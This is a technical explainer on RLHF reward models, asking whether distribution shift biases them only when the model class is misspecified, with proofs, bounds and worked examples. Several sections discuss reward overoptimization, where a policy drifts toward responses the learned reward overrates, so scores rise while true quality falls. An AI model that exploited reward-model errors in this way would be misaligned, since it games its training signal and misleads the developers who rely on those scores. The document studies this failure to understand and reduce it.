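# Does Distribution Shift Harm Reward Models Only When the Model Class Is Misspecified?

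## Reward models, covariate shift and model classes

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system marks the better of two responses. They then use its scores in place of that judgement to train the language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If this training pushes hard enough towards high scores, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. One explanation draws on a result in statistics about fitting a function to data from one distribution and using it on another. According to that result, in the limit of unlimited data, a change in the distribution of inputs biases the fit only if the true function lies outside the set of functions being fitted.

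In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme for learning what the user wants as a reward function and leaving how to achieve it to reinforcement learning. They assumed that enough model capacity and the right training algorithm could extract a user's intentions from data. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

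### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. For each prompt, the developers sample two responses and an annotator picks one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

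A comparison records which response won, and nothing about the margin. The usual bridge from wins to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $s$ for the prompt, $a$ and $b$ for the two responses, and $r(s,a)$ for the reward of response $a$. The probability that an annotator prefers $a$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

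Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the network, developers minimize the average over all comparisons of the logistic loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big),$$

where $a_w$ is the response that won and $a_l$ the one that lost. If the network puts the winner two points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13; if it puts the winner two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$. The expected loss on the pair is then lowest at a score difference of $\log 3$, about 1.1, which is exactly the difference at which the formula returns 75%.

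The network is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. If developers trained only the new layer, the procedure would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, as Liu and colleagues point out. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each vector has 4,096 entries. In practice, developers train the whole network. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the loss.

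### How optimization moves the responses

The language model under training is the policy: for each prompt, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

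Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution, which Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

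Optimizing the policy against the reward model therefore shifts the distribution of responses that the reward model scores. Suppose an odd response has probability 1 in 10,000 under the starting policy, and the reward model mistakenly scores it five points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. After optimization, the odd response, which the annotators very likely never saw, makes up 69% of the output.

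Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. This too shifts the distribution, but no response can become more than $N$ times as likely as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for the KL divergence, which gives about 6 for $N = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $N = 60{,}000$.

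As the policy is optimized, the responses the reward model scores drift away from those it was trained on. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that optimization leads the policy to exactly the kinds of responses that the reward model typically scores inaccurately. They write that the usual remedy is to collect new comparisons after some policy training. This takes time and money, and the problem remains between collections.

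### Covariate shift

A covariate is the input of a prediction problem. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, $x = (s,a,b)$, and the label $y$ records which response the annotator prefers. The source distribution is the distribution of inputs in the training data, and the target distribution is that of the inputs on which the reward model is later used, such as pairs of responses from the optimized policy. Covariate shift means that $p(x)$ differs between source and target while $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels for a given input, stays the same.

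A change in how annotators label responses is a different problem from covariate shift. If a company replaces its crowd workers with physicians, the same two answers to a medical question may get a different verdict, and no amount of data from the crowd workers will reveal this. Under pure covariate shift, the annotators would judge the new responses by the same rule as before, but they haven't labeled them yet.

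Shift can come from the prompts as well as the policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, treat the two separately because users may send different questions from those in the training data even if the policy never changes. They call the overall mismatch "reward shift", which can mislead because the true reward stays fixed in their analysis.

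### Model classes, density ratios and coverage

A model class is the set of all functions that the chosen architecture and loss can represent. As a crude example, if a scorer's output must be a straight-line function of word count alone, its model class consists of scorers that always favour longer answers, scorers that always favour shorter ones, and one that scores all lengths equally.

A model class is well-specified if it contains the true distribution of labels, and misspecified otherwise. Suppose the annotators' true reward is a parabola in word count, with its peak at 300 words. The class of parabolas is then well-specified, and the class of straight lines is misspecified. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on covariate shift, gives a similar example, in which a straight line fitted to points on the left of a curve passes close to them but misses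 the points on the right. The chapter adds that models in practice are misspecified "to a greater or lesser extent", and that the useful case to study is an approximately correct model.

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the right answer as data grow without limit. As developers add more comparisons between answers of 50 to 250 words, the fitted parabola's peak converges to 300 words, so the parabola correctly ranks a 400-word answer above a 600-word one. The fitted straight line converges to an upward slope, so it ranks the 600-word answer first however many comparisons the developers add. With only twenty comparisons, even the parabola's peak might land at 200 or 500 words. The part of the error that comes from having finite data is called estimation error, and it shrinks as data grow.

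The density ratio of an input is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

If answers of more than 400 words make up 1% of the source and 20% of the target, their density ratio is 20. For a pair of responses to the same prompt, the ratio is the product of the two responses' own ratios, so a pair of such answers has a ratio of 400. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives this product form. Under covariate shift, the probability of the label given the pair is the same in the source and the target, so it cancels out of the ratio. In importance weighting, developers multiply each training example's loss by its density ratio to fit the reward model to the target distribution.

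Coverage describes how well the source data represent the inputs that matter under the target. A dataset with no answers above 400 words has no coverage of long answers. Tang and colleagues measure coverage as the root mean square of the density ratio under the source. This coefficient is 1 when source and target are identical and grows as they diverge. It is about 2.2 for the shift from 1% to 20% long answers, and about 69 for the odd response that went from 1 in 10,000 to 69% of the output.

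Ackermann and colleagues note that the density ratio between two language models always exists in theory, because a language model gives every possible response some positive probability. This guarantee is less useful in practice, because a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 100,000 comparisons.

### Overoptimization and the gold-reward setup

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In language models, the symptoms include repetitive and needlessly long answers and, in early experiments without a KL penalty, nonsensical text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with a finite set of outputs, where the learned reward overrates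 some low-quality outputs that are rare at first. As the penalty weakens, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. Overoptimization can also occur when the largest error is on an output that is already common. In that case, a search over a restricted family of policies ends at a true reward of 0.04 and a learned reward of 0.87.

Measuring the pattern with human annotators is expensive because every stage of optimization requires many new judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the annotators with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, and then optimized policies against the proxies. Since the gold model can score any response at almost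 no cost, they could track the gold reward throughout optimization, and they saw it rise and then fall.

Later studies have kept this design but used different gold models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a gold model built on Llama3-8B and trained on 57,000 preference pairs to relabel 30,000 examples for the proxies. Ackermann and colleagues use a publicly available 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model.

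Three features of the setup affect what it can show. The gold model never changes, so the labelling rule stays fixed and the policy's drift is covariate shift in the strict sense. The gold model is also usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the gap between human preferences and a network of finite capacity, which is supposed to be too limited to capture them. The design therefore assumes a capacity gap rather than testing for one. Finally, Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such certainty only when the difference in reward is infinite, so their labels do not follow the formula exactly, and they rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards to compensate.

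### The question and three accounts

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) write in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that covariate shift matters for fitting parameters only when the model is misspecified, summarizing a result from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). They also report the criticism that a complex enough model would solve the problem, and reply that a model with too much complexity has a huge variance. For reward models, the question is whether distribution shift does harm only because the model class is misspecified, and there are three accounts of the failure to consider.

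Ackermann and colleagues hold that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that the true human reward lies outside the class of functions it can represent. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, the model would learn only the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for the optimized policy's responses. If they are right, a larger network should help, and so should importance weighting.

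A rival account is that reward models are trained on too little data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that today's large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified, though they are writing about supervised learning in general. If that holds for reward models, the remaining problem is estimation error, which can be large wherever the source data contain little information about the target. The remedy would be to collect more comparisons, especially of the kind of response the policy now produces.

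The preference model may also be wrong, meaning the Bradley–Terry formula and the single reward function behind it. Casper and colleagues call reward modelling "doubly-misspecified" because one person's values are hard to express as a reward function and a single function cannot represent many people who disagree. The studies they cite report agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both between annotators and between annotators and researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling the judgements of many evaluators yields a score that reflects the aggregation rule rather than a neutral "human preference". This is also misspecification in the formal sense, since the model class depends on the loss as well as the architecture, but a larger network would not fix it. If 60% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $b$ to $c$, and 60% prefer $c$ to $a$, then no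 network of any size can assign scores that reproduce all three majorities.

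## Why a well-specified model survives covariate shift

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that minimize the average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model is a log loss with two possible labels, so ordinary reward model training is maximum likelihood estimation. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* compares maximum likelihood with variants that weight each training example according to its input. As data grow without limit, the unweighted version is best if the model is correctly specified, and weighting by the density ratio is best if it is misspecified.

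### The proof

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of labels for an input $x$, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ the distribution that the model gives with parameters $\theta$. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, take one input at a time and credit Shimodaira with the first analysis of this kind. For a single input, the expected log loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)}_{H(x)} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}_x(\theta)}.$$

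The terms in $\log p$ cancel, which leaves the left-hand side. $H(x)$ is the label entropy, the loss that remains even with exactly the right probabilities, because annotators disagree. It does not depend on $\theta$. $\mathrm{KL}_x(\theta)$ is the KL divergence between the true label distribution and the model's. It is never negative, because $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, and so

$$-\mathrm{KL}_x(\theta) = \sum_y p \log\frac{q_\theta}{p} \;\le\; \sum_y p\Big(\frac{q_\theta}{p} - 1\Big) = \sum_y q_\theta - \sum_y p = 0.$$

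The expected loss equals the label entropy only if the model's predicted distribution matches the true label distribution. For example, if 75% of annotators prefer one response of a pair, the label entropy is 0.562. A model that predicts 60% has an expected loss of 0.612, and the extra 0.050 is the KL divergence.

Averaging over an input distribution $P$ gives the total loss:

$$L_P(\theta) = \sum_x P(x)\,H(x) + \sum_x P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x(\theta).$$

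Suppose the class is well-specified, so that some $\theta^*$ reproduces the true label distribution at every input. Then $\mathrm{KL}_x(\theta^*) = 0$ for every $x$, and the second sum is zero whatever $P$ is. The sum cannot be negative, so $\theta^*$ minimizes the loss under any $P$. Covariate shift changes only $P$, so the same $\theta^*$ minimizes the loss under both the source and target distributions. With enough source data, the average training loss approaches $L_{\text{source}}$, and its minimizer approaches $\theta^*$.

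If the class is misspecified, no $\theta$ brings the divergence to zero everywhere. Minimizing it then means allowing errors on some inputs to reduce them on others, with each input weighted by $P(x)$. A different input distribution therefore usually gives a different minimizer.

The argument works for squared error as well as log loss. Expected squared error at an input is the variance of the label plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) turns the result into a definition by calling a fitted quantity well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Under this definition, the slope of a least-squares line is well-specified whenever the true mean is linear, even if the noise is not Gaussian or varies from input to input.

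The result does not require a fixed, finite number of parameters either. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, whose model class can be infinite-dimensional. They proved that the fit converges to the projection of the true function onto the class, which is the member of the class closest to the true function in average squared distance. That average is taken over the training input distribution, so the projection generally changes when the distribution does. But if the true function belongs to the class, the projection is the true function itself, whatever the distribution.

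### An example with three lengths

Suppose responses have length 0, 1 or 2, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 respectively, so annotators favor medium-length answers. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the reward model can only represent rewards of the form $\theta \times \text{length}$. The training and target data contain the same two kinds of pair, in reversed proportions.

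| Pair of lengths | Annotators who prefer the longer response | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 73% | 90% | 10% | 1/9 |
| (1, 2) | 27% | 10% | 90% | 9 |

In both kinds of pair, the lengths differ by one, so the model puts the longer response ahead by $\theta$ and predicts that it wins with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. It has one probability to offer for two situations. The log loss is lowest when that probability equals the overall share of wins for the longer response, which on the source is

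$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.269 = 0.685, \qquad \theta = \log\frac{0.685}{0.315} \approx +0.78.$$

On the target, the shares swap, so the longer response wins 31.5% of the time and the best value is $\theta \approx -0.78$. A model fitted to the source scores longer responses higher, when it should score them lower on the target. More source data would only bring the estimate of $\theta$ closer to the source value of $+0.78$.

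This problem is hard to detect on the source distribution, where the fitted model has an expected loss of 0.623, compared with a label entropy of 0.582, and its ranking agrees with the majority of annotators on 90% of pairs. On the target distribution, its ranking agrees with the majority on only 10% of pairs, and its loss is 0.910, worse than the 0.693 from assigning each response a probability of one half. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes more generally that a model is more likely to look well-specified over a narrow range of inputs, where a crude approximation is good enough.

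Now let the model class include a squared term, so that the reward is $\theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$ for a response of length $x$. The lead of the longer response is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ in the pair (0, 1) and $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2$ in the pair (1, 2). Setting these equal to the true leads, $+1$ and $-1$, gives $\theta_1 = 2$ and $\theta_2 = -1$. The reward is then $2x - x^2$, which is 0, 1 and 0 at lengths 0, 1 and 2. The KL divergence is zero on both kinds of pair, so the fit is the same whether the mix is 90 to 10 or 10 to 90.

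### Importance weighting

With importance weighting, a misspecified model can still reach its target optimum from source data. The reason is a one-line identity. Write $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the expected loss at input $x$. Then

$$\sum_x P_{\text{source}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}\,\ell_\theta(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\,\ell_\theta(x).$$

In the example, the (0, 1) pairs get a weight of 1/9 and the (1, 2) pairs a weight of 9. Out of every 1,000 source comparisons, the longer response wins about 658 of the 900 short pairs and 27 of the 100 long ones. After weighting, these wins count as 73 and 242, for a total of 315 out of 1,000, which matches the target. The fit moves from $+0.78$ to $-0.78$. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified problems of this kind, unweighted maximum likelihood is inconsistent and the weighted version is consistent.

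Weighting finds the model in the class that does best on the target distribution, but that model may still be poor. The weighted line wrongly ranks responses of length 0 above those of length 1, but this adds little to its error on the target because such pairs are rare there.

Held-out data need the same correction. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, estimates the loss on the source. In the example, it would give 0.623 for the fit with $\theta = +0.78$. Weighting the held-out pairs by 1/9 and 9 would give the true target loss of 0.910. Kimura and Hino add that in experiments by Kouw and Loog, several estimates of the weighted loss were consistently too low.

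Weighting makes the fit less stable, because a few heavily weighted examples with unusual labels can dominate it. Kimura and Hino describe two remedies that make the estimates steadier but add some bias. The first raises the density ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The second replaces the source probability in the denominator with a mixture of the source and the target, which keeps every weight below $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the target's share of the mixture. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$ in the three-length example, the first remedy gives weights of 1/3 and 3, and the second gives 0.2 and 1.8. Both make the two kinds of pair count equally, so the fit gives $\theta = 0$, halfway between the source and target answers. Shimodaira recommended choosing the weights by an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss, because the best choice for a moderate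 amount of data lies between no weights and full weights.

The density ratio is also usually unknown. Estimating the two densities and dividing them works badly in high dimensions, so Sugiyama and colleagues fit the ratio directly, choosing the weights that minimize the KL divergence between the target and the reweighted source. Estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the correction matters most. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, show that errors in the estimated ratio carry over into the fitted parameters and can shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error. Their method adds a separate, flexible estimate of the label's expected value, and it is consistent if either this estimate or the estimated density ratio is consistent.

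Weighting the source data by the density ratio is unnecessary when the model is well specified. The true model minimizes the expected loss under every input distribution, so weighting adds noise to the estimate without changing its limit. Ge and colleagues find that the weighted version has a larger error bound than the unweighted one, and their analysis of the weighted version requires the density ratio to be bounded.

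It is still unclear whether weighting helps neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the training loss changed a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes. A plausible reason is that a network that fits every training label has almost no loss left to reweight. Gogolashvili and colleagues also cite later theoretical work that finds a benefit from weighting in neural networks.

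Reweighting the data should not significantly change a well-specified fit, so it can serve as a test. The econometrician Halbert White proposed fitting the same data under different weights and treating a significant difference between the fits as evidence of misspecification. Buja and colleagues applied this idea to a linear regression of homeless counts in Los Angeles census tracts, refitting it many times with more weight on tracts around a different value of one variable each time. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high, much like the sign change in the three-length example. The coefficient on industrial land barely changed. A lack of change does not prove that the model is well specified, since other weights might have changed the fit.

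### When misspecification does no lasting harm

The proof shows that a lasting bias requires misspecification, but there are several ways a misspecified model can also avoid being harmed by a shift.

Sometimes one member of a model class is the best available at every input, even though it is wrong at all of them. Suppose the true reward equals length, so that the longer response leads by one point in both the (0, 1) and (1, 2) pairs, but the model can only use values of $\theta$ up to 0.5. The best value is then 0.5 for both kinds of pair. The model understates every difference, but changing the mix of pairs does not change the fit. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, call a member that is best at every input a pointwise dominator. Every well-specified class has one under log loss, and so do some misspecified classes, including any with only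 one member.

The shift may also not affect what the model gets wrong. If users started asking about cooking instead of history, but the annotators' length preferences and the 90 to 10 mix of pairs stayed the same, the straight-line fit would still be $+0.78$.

Misspecification can also be too slight to matter. Wen and colleagues give the example of a gentle curve that a straight line follows closely over the whole range of inputs, so the best line does nearly as well as the true curve on every target distribution within that range. In their contrasting example, the true curve is cubic, the training inputs are spread over a wide interval, and the test inputs cluster in the middle, where a line quite different from the one fitted to the training data would fit far better.

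To find out which situation a dataset is in, the researchers set up a game in which a learner picks parameters to minimize the loss and an adversary reweights the data, within limits, to maximize it. If the ordinary fit does clearly worse against the adversary than a fit designed to resist it, some shift within those limits would make a different model preferable. For linear models on ten datasets, the difference was statistically significant on two, which covered liver disorders and car fuel consumption. Reweighting lowered the test loss on those two, but on the others it brought no significant gain and sometimes increased the loss. When the researchers replaced the linear models with more flexible ones, the difference was no longer significant on any dataset.

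Wen and colleagues believe that almost all models are misspecified on real data, so the misspecification was probably harmless on the eight datasets that passed. But they used a medium-strength adversary, and they report that a strong enough one would have shown that every dataset needed correction. This matters for reward models because optimizing a policy for a high score puts strong pressure on the inputs.

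### Conditions for the result

The proof assumes pure covariate shift, with the same labelling rule in the source and the target. It also needs some link between the source and target inputs, such as overlap, which means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. With overlap, a well-specified model that fits the source perfectly also has the right label distribution on the target. Importance weighting requires overlap, because an input that can occur in the target but never occurs in the source has an infinite density ratio. Feng and Tian say this case generally cannot be corrected.

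The other link is identifiability, which means that only one set of parameters fits the source perfectly. Feng and Tian express it as a curvature condition, which requires the source loss to rise steeply enough as the parameters move away from the truth. Identifiability can sometimes make up for missing overlap. In the three-length example, the source contains no pairs of lengths 0 and 2, but its other two kinds of pair determine the whole parabola. The parabola correctly predicts a tie between lengths 0 and 2, while the straight line predicts that the response of length 2 wins 83% of the time. If the source had contained only (0, 1) pairs, infinitely many parabolas would have fitted it equally well.

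Some failures of identifiability are harmless, such as being able to add a constant to all rewards for a prompt. Ge and colleagues study a similar case, in which the label depends on the square of a linear function of the input. Reversing the sign of every parameter does not change the predictions, and their guarantee still holds.

Consistency holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if training finds the minimum of the loss. Ge and colleagues assume for their main theorem that the training loss has a single local minimum, which can't be guaranteed for a neural network. Even a perfect optimizer can miss the true parameter values if developers penalize large parameters. Buja and colleagues work out the case of ridge regression, which adds such a penalty to least squares. With one input variable and a true slope of $\beta_0$, the fitted slope is $\beta_0\, m/(m+c)$, where $m$ is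 the mean square of the input and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. With $c = 1$, the fitted slope is half the true slope if $m = 1$ and nine tenths of it if $m = 9$. The fit therefore depends on the input distribution even though the model class contains the true function. This bias disappears if the penalty shrinks to zero as the data grow.

Finally, the standard account assumes that the target distribution is fixed in advance. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) analyses covariate shift in which the target distribution, and therefore the density ratio, depends on the deployed model. Optimizing a policy against a reward model creates this kind of dependence. In the three-length example, a positive $\theta$ pushes the policy towards long responses. If its output then consists mostly of (1, 2) pairs, refitting gives a negative $\theta$, which pushes the policy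 back towards short responses and (0, 1) pairs. The next refit gives a positive $\theta$ again, so the straight line has no stable target to adapt to.

A well-specified model class avoids the cycle in the limit of infinite data, because the true parameters are optimal for every input distribution, including the one produced by optimizing against them. With finite data, the distribution's dependence on the estimate can hurt even a well-specified model, because optimization favours responses that the current estimate overrates.

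### Three parts of the error on the target

Let $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ be the best parameters in the class for the source and the target, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters actually fitted to a finite source sample. Write $L_T$ for the expected loss on the target and $H_T$ for the average label entropy there. The avoidable loss on the target is then the sum of three differences:

$$L_T(\hat\theta) - H_T = \underbrace{L_T(\theta_T) - H_T}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L_T(\theta_S) - L_T(\theta_T)}_{\text{shift bias}} + \underbrace{L_T(\hat\theta) - L_T(\theta_S)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

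Approximation error is the error that the best model in the class still makes on the target. Shift bias is the extra loss from using the source optimum instead of the target optimum. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample. Ge and colleagues measure performance against the best model in the class, so their "excess risk" is the sum of shift bias and estimation error.

With unlimited data, the estimation error is zero, and the three-length example gives the following values on the target.

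| Model and fit | Approximation error | Shift bias | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, unweighted | 0.041 | 0.287 | 0.328 |
| Straight line, weighted | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Parabola, unweighted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classical result rules out shift bias for a well-specified class. Such a class also has no approximation error, by definition, with or without shift. The result does not bound the shift bias of a misspecified class, and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the understanding of how shift and misspecification interact "fairly immature".

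A shift can also change the approximation error of a misspecified class. On a target with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the best straight line has $\theta = 0$ and an approximation error of 0.111, compared with 0.041 when the split is 90 to 10. Weighting cannot reduce this error, because the line is already the best one for that target.

Estimation error is present whether or not the class is well-specified. It can even be negative for a misspecified class, if chance moves the fitted $\theta$ from $+0.78$ towards the target's $-0.78$. When the class is well-specified, estimation error is the only part left, and it depends on the shift. For example, if (1, 2) pairs make up a tenth of the comparisons in the source and nine tenths in the target, the parabola's accuracy on the target depends mainly on a tenth of its training data.

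## How misspecification error grows with the shift

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy bound the target error of least-squares regression with a misspecified model class. The bound depends on how far the class is from the truth and on how large the density ratio can get.

### The bound and its two terms

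Let $f^*(x)$ be the expected label at input $x$, and let the model class $\mathcal F$ contain $|\mathcal F|$ functions. Suppose that one of them, $\bar f$, is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$ at every input, and that no input is more than $C$ times as likely under the target as under the source. Least squares picks the function $\hat f$ with the smallest average squared error on $n$ source examples. If labels and predictions lie between $-1$ and $1$, then with high probability, and up to constant factors,

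$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; C\varepsilon^2 + \frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{n}.$$

With unlimited data the proof is short. On the source, $\bar f$ has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$. Least squares finds the function with the smallest source error, so the error of $\hat f$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ as well. Moving to the target multiplies the squared error at each input by its density ratio $w(x)$, which is at most $C$:

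$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(x)(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] \le C\varepsilon^2.$$

With $n$ examples, the upper bound on the source error rises to $3\varepsilon^2 + 56\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/(3n)$ and holds with probability $1-\delta$. The factor $C$ multiplies both terms.

The term $C\varepsilon^2$ covers both approximation error and shift bias. It does not contain $n$, so more source data cannot reduce it. The other term, estimation error, is about 0.05 with 100,000 examples and 0.005 with a million, for a class of a million functions with $C = 16$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Amortila and colleagues interpret the $C$ in this term as a loss of sample size, so 100,000 source examples with $C = 16$ are about as useful as 6,250 target examples.

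The misspecification term vanishes for every $C$ when $\varepsilon = 0$, which agrees with the classical result. If $\varepsilon$ is small but nonzero, the size of the term also depends on the shift. Keeping $C\varepsilon^2$ below 0.01 requires an $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 when there is no shift, but below about 0.003 when $C = 1{,}000$. The argument by Ge and colleagues that large models are approximately well-specified is therefore incomplete for reward models unless it includes an estimate of $C$.

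### A fit that reaches the bound

Amortila and colleagues call this effect misspecification amplification, and they prove, using a class of only two functions, that it can affect least squares in full. To translate their construction to responses, suppose people rate single responses thumbs up or thumbs down, and the true chance of a thumbs up is 50% for every response. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 16$, and let the target consist of one particular sixteenth of the source.

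| Function | Prediction on 15/16 of the source | Prediction on the other 1/16 | Squared error on source | Squared error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\bar f$ | 60% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| $f_{\text{bad}}$ | 50% | 89% | 0.0095 | 0.1521 |

Least squares picks $f_{\text{bad}}$, because 0.0095 is less than 0.0100. $f_{\text{bad}}$ can be wrong by any amount below $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon = 0.4$ on the sixteenth of the source that becomes the target and still have the lower source error. Its target error can therefore get arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2 = 0.16$, although a function with an error of 0.01 was available.

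The error of $\bar f$ is spread evenly over the inputs. The fitted function must have the same average error on the source, but that error can be concentrated anywhere.

Amplification becomes unavoidable if the class is close to the truth only on average over the source. A class containing only $f_{\text{bad}}$ meets this weaker condition, and any method restricted to that class must choose $f_{\text{bad}}$. Being close at every input is a demanding condition for a reward model, because it includes responses that almost never appear before optimization.

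### Best-of-N as the shift

Best-of-N can return a response $a$ only if $a$ is among the $N$ draws. Each draw produces $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, so the chance that $a$ appears at least once is at most $N\pi_0(a \mid s)$. The density ratio over single responses is therefore at most $N$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability when no two responses have the same score. Let $F$ be the probability that a draw scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $a$ if all $N$ draws score no higher than $a$ but not all score strictly lower, which has probability $F^N - (F^-)^N$. Dividing by $\pi_0(a \mid s) = F - F^-$ gives

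$$w(a) = \frac{F^N - (F^-)^N}{F - F^-} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} F^{\,N-1-\ell}\,(F^-)^{\ell}.$$

Each of the $N$ terms lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is again at most $N$. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves the same limit with ties allowed. For a rare response that outscores a share $u$ of all draws, the ratio is close to $Nu^{N-1}$. With $N = 16$, that is 0.0005 at the median, 7.4 at the 95th percentile and 16 at the top. Only responses above roughly the 83rd percentile become more common.

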